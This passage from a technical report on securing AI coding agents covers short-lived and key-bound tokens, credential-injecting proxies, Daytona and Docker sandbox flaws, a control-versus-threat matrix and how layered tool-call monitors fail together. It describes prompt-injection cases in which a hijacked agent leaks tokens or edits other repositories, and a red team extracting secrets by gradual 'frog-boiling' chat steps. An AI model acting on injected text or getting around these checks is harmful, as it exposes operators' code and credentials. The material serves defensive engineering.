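The bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after each release and then left them alone for weeks, so much of the costly misuse came later. About a month after the last release, one key received 143 requests in under a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that the keys were being held for a buyer. If the keys had expired after an hour, this later misuse would not have been possible.

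Permissions also mattered, since nobody in the second round used any of the OpenAI or Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions to run a model at the owner's expense. All the keys were left in public, where bots constantly search, so the timings are weak evidence about an attacker who targets one company's test server.

Short-lived tokens offer less protection during long tasks. An agent that works for eight hours needs its one-hour token renewed several times. If code in its environment can request the renewal, an attacker who stays there has access for as long as the agent runs. Some of the agents that NVIDIA tested had OAuth refresh tokens in their environments. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so stealing one largely defeats the purpose of making access tokens short-lived. In the November campaign, the attacker also added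 a login key to the compromised machines and could have used it to collect each new token as it arrived.

### Tokens bound to a key

Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, but using a key-bound token also requires a private key. DPoP, an OAuth extension published in 2023, provides key-bound tokens.

The program creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it requests a token. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that public key in the token. With every later request, the program uses its private key to sign a proof that names the token, the address, the type of request and the time. The service checks that the proof is recent and that the signature matches the fingerprint. Somebody who copies the token from a log can't sign a new proof without the private key. An old proof is of little use because it works only briefly, for one type of request to one address.

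Binding a token to a private key fails if the thief can copy the key too, for instance because the program keeps both in one folder. The key has to stay in a security chip or in a separate process outside the agent's environment. The issuer and the service also both have to support the scheme. GitHub's app tokens don't use it, so they work for anyone who presents them.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar arrangement for SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their code. The private key stays on the developer's computer. A process in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the key. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore can't use the key after the sandbox shuts down, but while it runs, they can request any signature the agent could.

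### Secrets in the agent's environment

An agent with a shell can print its environment variables, so anyone who can steer the agent can ask it to print any secrets stored there. Programmers are usually advised to pass secrets to a program this way, which avoids writing them to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the container.

In tests in 2026, NVIDIA's red team found tokens in environment variables, code repositories, settings files and command histories. It extracted these secrets through the chat, despite the network limits, by moving each conversation forward in small steps, which NVIDIA calls "frog-boiling". NVIDIA doesn't report how many attempts this took or how many agents resisted, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

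NVIDIA recommends storing secrets in a dedicated secrets manager and keeping them out of the model's context and the environment where the agent runs. If a task needs a credential, the agent should get a narrow, short-lived one, which the operator should revoke when the task ends.

A flaw at the sandbox company Daytona shows that keeping a secret only in memory may not protect it. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), connecting to a sandbox with Daytona's own tools also passed an API credential to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory. By default, sandbox users had administrator rights without a password, so anyone with a shell there could read the credential and impersonate the customer's account. That could give them access to the organisation's other sandboxes and their files.

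A researcher reported the flaw on 9 April 2026, and Daytona fixed it in under five hours. Its proxy now removes the credential from each request before the request enters the sandbox, which suggests that the code inside never needed it. Daytona found no sign of theft, but it concedes that a thief's requests would have looked like ordinary traffic in its logs, so it told affected customers to replace their keys.

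### The credential-injecting proxy

A credential-injecting proxy lets an agent use a service without holding the secret. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent's environment contains a placeholder instead of the key. The agent sends its request with the placeholder, and a proxy on the host recognises the destination, puts the real key in the authentication header, and forwards the request.

Several sandbox companies now offer credential injection. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a version with separate rules for each sandbox. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* explains how Agenta uses Daytona's version to tie each key to a single host. A request to any other host carries only the placeholder, which is useless to an attacker who receives it.

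Most requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt them to insert the key, which also means managing certificates. Anthropic describes an alternative in which the agent calls a custom tool with ordinary arguments, and a service outside the agent's environment makes the authenticated request. The reviewer's comment tool can work this way, with the token in the harness. A custom tool avoids decryption, but somebody has to write one for each service.

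The risk also depends on where the secret is placed in the request. Docker's normal method changes only the authentication header. An experimental option replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the request, which some services require. This is riskier because services often store and display other parts of a request, such as the text of a comment.

Docker's documentation also lists exceptions: an agent configuration can specify that the real login token enters the sandbox, and logging in from inside some third-party agents stores it there. An operator who relies on the proxy has to check for both. The proxy can also fetch a key from a password manager when needed and keeps it for 55 minutes by default. This limit applies only to the proxy's copy, and the key itself remains valid until it expires or its issuer revokes it.

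The main limit of these proxies is that a hijacked agent can still use the secret by sending requests through them. Suppose the company moves its original 90-day token into a proxy and changes nothing else. An attacker then uses injected text to make the agent alter a file in another of the 40 repositories. The agent sends the request with a placeholder, the proxy adds the token, and GitHub makes the change. The proxy has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on an attacker's behalf. The tests could also send such a request, without involving the model, if they could reach the proxy.

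| Arrangement | What an attacker can do with a copy of what the environment holds | What a hijacked agent can do during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day token in the environment | Use it anywhere, for 45 days on average | Everything the token permits |
| One-hour token in the environment | Use it anywhere, for up to an hour | Everything the token permits |
| Key-bound token, with the private key outside | Almost nothing | Everything the token permits, by requesting signatures |
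| Secret in an injecting proxy | Nothing | Everything the token permits that the proxy will forward |

The proxy forces an attacker to work through the agent's environment while that environment is running. It can also log every request and refuse those outside the current repository. To limit what a hijacked agent can do, the company needs that restriction or a narrower token.

### Claude Cowork's session token

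Claude Cowork gives the virtual machine a revocable token with reduced permissions for each session. The user's own credentials stay on the host in the keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords.

Anthropic argues that a credential can't be stolen from the sandbox if it never enters it, whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or a model looking for an unexpected way to finish its task. This applies to the user's credentials in the keychain. The session token does enter the virtual machine, where code could copy it, but its reduced permissions and the option of revoking it limit the damage. The arrangement also didn't prevent the upload through Anthropic's own API, because the attacker supplied their own key.

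### When the proxy sends the key to the wrong place

A proxy that holds secrets must send them only to the right destinations. *CVE-2026-136998*, published by Endor Labs on 30 November 2026, reports that Docker Sandboxes could send secrets to the wrong place. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found the flaw in how Docker handled agent kits, which are packaged configurations that developers download from other people.

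A kit lists the services it needs keys for and where the proxy should send them. The first time a developer runs a third-party kit, Docker prompts for approval and records the approved destinations. According to Docker's documentation, the developer is prompted again if a kit later requests a destination outside that record. But The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service and ignored the recorded destinations. A kit approved with a legitimate destination could name a different one in a later version, and the proxy would send the real key there without a new prompt.

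Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own machine, and nobody has reported a real attack. Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, share the faulty code. The log recorded the connection as allowed but didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so a developer who checked it afterwards would have seen nothing odd.

Docker introduced the flaw in September, along with the approval system, and fixed it on 30 November in version 0.55.0. PCQuest reports that the new version enforces the approved destinations. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, Docker now also treats an approval that lists no destinations as no approval. That is the safe way to handle an empty list, and Anthropic's sandbox runtime once handled such lists incorrectly in its network rules.

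Kennedy rates the flaw's severity at 6.9 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale, while Docker rates it at 5.6. They differ on whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main concern for a company choosing its controls. Kennedy notes that a typical developer's GitHub token can be used to change the code in that developer's repositories. Docker also makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so one bad kit could expose a key that all the others use.

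A stronger hypervisor would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting either the Docker flaw or the Daytona flaw, because neither required an escape from the isolated machine. At Daytona, the customer's tools had put the credential inside the sandbox, where an attacker could read it. Docker kept the key outside the sandbox as intended, but its proxy was allowed to send the key across the boundary to whatever destination the kit specified.

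Shorter key lifetimes would have protected a developer from the Docker flaw only after the developer stopped running a malicious kit. The proxy adds a current key to each request, so until then the kit could have received every replacement key.

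## Matching controls to threats in one deployment

Most of the five controls affect more than one of the three threats, so a company has to judge the controls together. In the table below, "prevents" means a control that works as designed stops the threat's main harm. For untrusted code, the main harm is a takeover of the host; for prompt injection, it is an action the attacker chose; and for over-privileged identity, it is an action outside the task. "Limits" means the harm can still happen, but less often or with less damage.

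| Threat | Kernel isolation | Egress restriction | Tool permissioning | Least privilege | Short-lived credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code | Prevents: the code faces a different kernel | Limits: it can't contact unlisted hosts | No effect: permission to run tests covers whatever they contain | Limits: a stolen token permits little | Limits: a stolen token soon expires |
| Prompt injection | No effect: any kernel allows the request | Limits: permitted hosts can still receive data | Limits: an attacker can still misuse permitted tools | Limits: the agent can misuse only what the task needs | Limits: only after the session |
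| Over-privileged identity | No effect: the outside service decides | Limits: blocks only services the agent doesn't need | Limits: covers only calls through the harness | Prevents: the service refuses anything extra | Limits: the excess lasts an hour, not 90 days |

Only two of the 15 cells are marked "prevents", and neither is in the prompt injection row. The controls must allow the actions the agent's job requires, so an injected request for a favourable review gets past all five. Kernel isolation's effectiveness varies the most across the three threats, which is why Red Hat's virtual machine could contain Copy Fail and still leak the keys.

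These cells are judgements based on how the controls work, and few experiments test the controls together. The November survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers study isolation, access control and egress control separately, under different assumptions about the attacker.

At least one published mapping disagrees with the table. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) lists operating-system sandboxing as the relevant control for identity and privilege abuse by coding agents, while the table lists kernel isolation as having "no effect". The paper and the table probably refer to different boundaries. A sandbox that hides files can keep an agent from finding credentials on a developer's machine, which would have helped PocketOS. A separate kernel doesn't hide anything the operator has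 shared with the agent. Neither boundary can reduce the permissions of a token that the agent needs for its work.

### Four events, before and after

Suppose the company installs all five controls for its reviewer. The harness runs on one machine. The project's tests and the shell that the agent uses to search the code run in a microVM on a second machine. The microVM contains a copy of the repository but no token, and the second machine's network rules let it reach only the package mirror. The company destroys the microVM after each review.

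Besides the shell, the model has one tool that reads the current pull request and one that comments on it. Neither tool takes a repository as an argument. The harness's token covers one repository instead of 40 and lasts an hour instead of 90 days. A proxy lets the harness contact only the model provider and this repository's addresses at GitHub.

The third column names the first control that each attempt runs into.

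| Event | Before the controls | First control that stops it | If that control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test dependency attacks the kernel | It takes over the company's server and can read the token | Kernel isolation | The code controls the second machine, including its network rules and any other reviews there, but finds no token |
| A comment tells the agent to send its environment to an outside host | A stranger receives the 90-day token | Egress restriction | The stranger receives an environment without a token, but could also ask for the private code |
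| A comment tells the agent to change another repository | GitHub accepts the change in any of 39 others | Tool permissioning | The proxy refuses the address, and GitHub would refuse the token |
| The agent overwrites a branch by mistake | The branch loses work | Egress restriction | The microVM has no credential to send, and the harness's token can't write code |

The first event shows why the harness needs its own machine. If the harness shared the second machine, code that escaped from the microVM would have access to the token. Only the token's narrow permissions and short lifetime would then limit the damage at GitHub.

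In the second event, the private code is still worth stealing once the token is gone. The tests need the code to run, so credential controls can't protect it, and only the network rules stop an injected command from sending it to an outsider.

If the tool rules failed in the third event, a hijacked agent could still edit or close pull requests in the current repository, because the token's comment permission covers both.

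In the fourth event, the network rules, which the company wrote to prevent theft, stop the mistake only because the agent in this layout doesn't fetch its own code. If it did, GitHub would need to be on the list of allowed sites. The company should rely on the token's lack of write permission to guard against mistakes, because that works whichever route the agent takes.

Least privilege and short lifetimes never come first in the table because GitHub checks the token last. They are also the only two of the five controls that still apply once a token has left the company's machines.

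GitHub's Agentic Workflows is a real system with a similar design. The agent's container holds no access tokens, and a separate container holds the GitHub token and reads the repository for the agent.

Coding work needs compilers, scripts and other programs, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the virtual machine's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off, because the agent can read anything sensitive outside those folders. The firewall and the containers that hold tokens also run on the same virtual machine as the agent, so a kernel flaw like Copy Fail could compromise all of them at once.

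### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of defence without saying how much protection each layer adds. The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

Suppose a malicious test tries to steal code that belongs to another review on the second machine. It has to break out of the microVM, which works in 5% of attempts, and then get the data past the network rules, which works in 10%. The chance that both layers fail is:

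P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The network rules run on the second machine, so an attacker who has broken out of the microVM can switch them off. The second factor is therefore 100% and the result is 5%, the same as with no network rules. If the failures were independent, the second factor would be 10% and the result would be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

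The company could move the network rules to a separate gateway. That should bring the figure closer to 0.5%, but it might not reach it, because an attacker who can break out of a microVM is probably also better than average at getting past a gateway.

The error can grow very large as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated, the same rate as for one safeguard.

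Multiplying also assumes that the attack has to get through every layer. An injected command can send the code in the microVM to an attacker without breaking out of the VM. Kernel isolation has no effect on this theft, so the risk stays at 10%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two layers of tool-call review fail together. It used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a reviewer should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

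| Pair of layers | Dangerous actions each layer missed | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these two models missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. Both came from the same vendor, but pairing models from different vendors brought no clear benefit. Combining a model with fixed rules seems to work better because the rules miss different actions.

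Yang developed the rule software himself and didn't test against an attacker who adapted to the defences, and he says the data don't prove independence. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set about cloud services, test pipelines and similar systems, which is close to the company's use. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three models had missed. A company that adds a layer should therefore measure what all the layers together miss.

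Layers can also fail together because the same people built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The controls on the third event in the example have a similar weakness. The harness, the proxy and GitHub would each refuse the change, but if the company's software takes the repository's name from one record when it sets up all three, a wrong name in that record defeats them all.

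### Checks from inside the environment

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found that the test machines had internet access, although Claude had been told in its prompt that it had none. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environment. The earliest incident dates from April 2026, but neither company noticed the missing boundary until a review in late July. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Trying to open an outside website from inside the environment would probably have exposed the problem in seconds.

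An operator can test each control without attacking anything. The checks below use a scratch repository that contains nothing of value.

| Control | Check | What a pass looks like | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel isolation | Print the kernel version inside the microVM and on its host | The versions differ | After any change to the image, the host or the software that starts the microVM |
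| Egress restriction | From the microVM, look up an unlisted name, connect to an unlisted site, and fetch a package from the mirror | The first two fail and the third works | At the start of every review |
| Tool permissioning | Send the harness a call that tries to comment in the scratch repository | The harness refuses, logs the rule, and sends nothing to GitHub | After any change to the rules or the harness |
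| Least privilege | With the harness's token, list the repositories it covers and try to create a test branch | The list has one entry, and GitHub refuses the branch | Weekly, and after any change to the app's permissions |
| Short-lived credentials | Keep the token from a test review and try to read the repository's name with it more than an hour later | GitHub rejects the token | Monthly, and after any change to the token service |

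The intervals are suggestions based on how easily each setting can change. NVIDIA advises organisations to validate their sandboxes regularly but doesn't say how often.

OpenStack's *Kata Containers* and Red Hat's *OpenShift sandboxed containers 101* describe comparing the guest's kernel version with the host's. If they match, the operator should look for the virtual machine's process on the host, because the guest may use the same kernel release. For gVisor, the operator can print the startup messages inside a container, which begin with "Starting gVisor". gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* warns that an attacker can easily fake these messages, so the operator should run this check in a fresh container, before any untrusted code has run there.

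The network check needs to include the request that should work, because without it a broken network would look like a working allowlist. Recording the reason for each failure also helps. In Red Hat's test, the proxy's reply included the destination and a message that the policy didn't permit it, and the receiving server logged nothing. A timeout is weaker evidence that the policy blocked the request, since the outside site may have been down.

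For the tool check, the operator should send the call straight to the harness instead of asking the model to make it. If the model declines, the operator won't find out whether the rule works.

The operator should also search the microVM for credentials left there by accident, starting with the files listed in Anthropic's deployment guide. The search should print only the names of files and variables, so that it doesn't copy secrets into a log.

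### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team in January 2026, divides its advice for coding agents into three mandatory and six recommended controls. This division differs from the one in the table of threats above.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Closest of the five controls |
|---|---|---|
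| Block network access to arbitrary sites | Mandatory | Egress restriction |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | None: a limit on files |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | None: a limit on files |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Least privilege, applied to files |
| Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks and tool servers | Recommended | None: widens the boundary |
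| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Kernel isolation |
| Ask for fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Tool permissioning |
| Inject only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Least privilege and short-lived credentials |
| Destroy and recreate the sandbox regularly | Recommended | None: limits what builds up over time |

NVIDIA wrote the list mainly to stop indirect prompt injection. Kernel isolation alone has no effect on that threat, so it makes sense that NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel. NVIDIA also names five weaknesses that remain after the three mandatory controls, including kernel flaws and the agent's access to secrets. The company's review agent runs contributors' code every day and needs a token to do its job, so a separate kernel and secret injection should also be mandatory for this agent.

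The two rules about writing files address a threat missing from the table, which is that a file changed inside the sandbox may later run outside it. Destroying the microVM after each review removes most of this risk for the reviewer, because nothing the agent writes there survives. The harness also has to ignore any settings files in the pull request.

NVIDIA gives little weight to rules about individual commands, because limits enforced by the operating system should make them redundant. That is mostly right for the reviewer's shell, but the comment tool sends its requests from the harness, outside the microVM, where a rule can check that each comment goes to the right pull request.

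By July 2026, NVIDIA's red team had changed its order of controls. Limits on who may use the agent now come first, followed by a sandbox for commands, egress restriction, and keeping secrets away from the agent. Most of the agents the team had tested since January were connected to chat. The reviewer doesn't take requests by chat, so the company can't simply copy that order.

### What to install first

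An agent that runs strangers' code first needs a separate kernel. Lighter sandboxes don't replace it. Wang and Zheng, for example, state that they trust the host's kernel and that their design doesn't cover flaws in it. When the company builds the microVM that provides the separate kernel, it can leave out the token and the open network, which is easier than removing them later from a server that other jobs use.

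If an agent reads strangers' text but doesn't run their code, egress restriction should come first when the agent has a shell, because filtering commands by rule is unreliable. When it has no shell, narrow tools should come first, because its tools determine nearly everything an injection can achieve. Meta's Rule of Two can help the company choose which ability to remove. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that fixed permissions can't distinguish a developer's request from one triggered by hostile text. The company should therefore allow only calls it could tolerate from an attacker.

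If the agent holds powerful credentials, the company should narrow their permissions before shortening their lifetime. Narrower permissions help both during and after the session, and they also limit the mistakes the agent can make. If a service doesn't offer a narrow token, the company can keep the broad one behind a tool that makes only the requests the task needs.

The company's reviewer combines all three conditions. The company should narrow the token on the first day, since that takes only an afternoon. GitHub would then refuse the changes in the third and fourth events, and a thief would get less from the first two. A microVM protects against a kernel attack, which could do the most damage, but moving the tests into one may take weeks, so that should come second. The company should move the shell along with the tests, into a microVM that has no token and can reach only the package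 mirror. This stops the first two events.

After those two steps, at least one control stops each of the four events. The narrow comment tool, the one-hour token and the harness's proxy then add more protection. The proxy can come last because it has to decrypt traffic to enforce rules about individual repositories, and the narrow token already enforces most of the same limits.

Until the microVM is ready, a maintainer should look at each outside contribution before its tests run. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar default for Agentic Workflows, which run only for people with write access or higher. That default would block a contractor who can only read and comment, but not someone using a stolen employee account.
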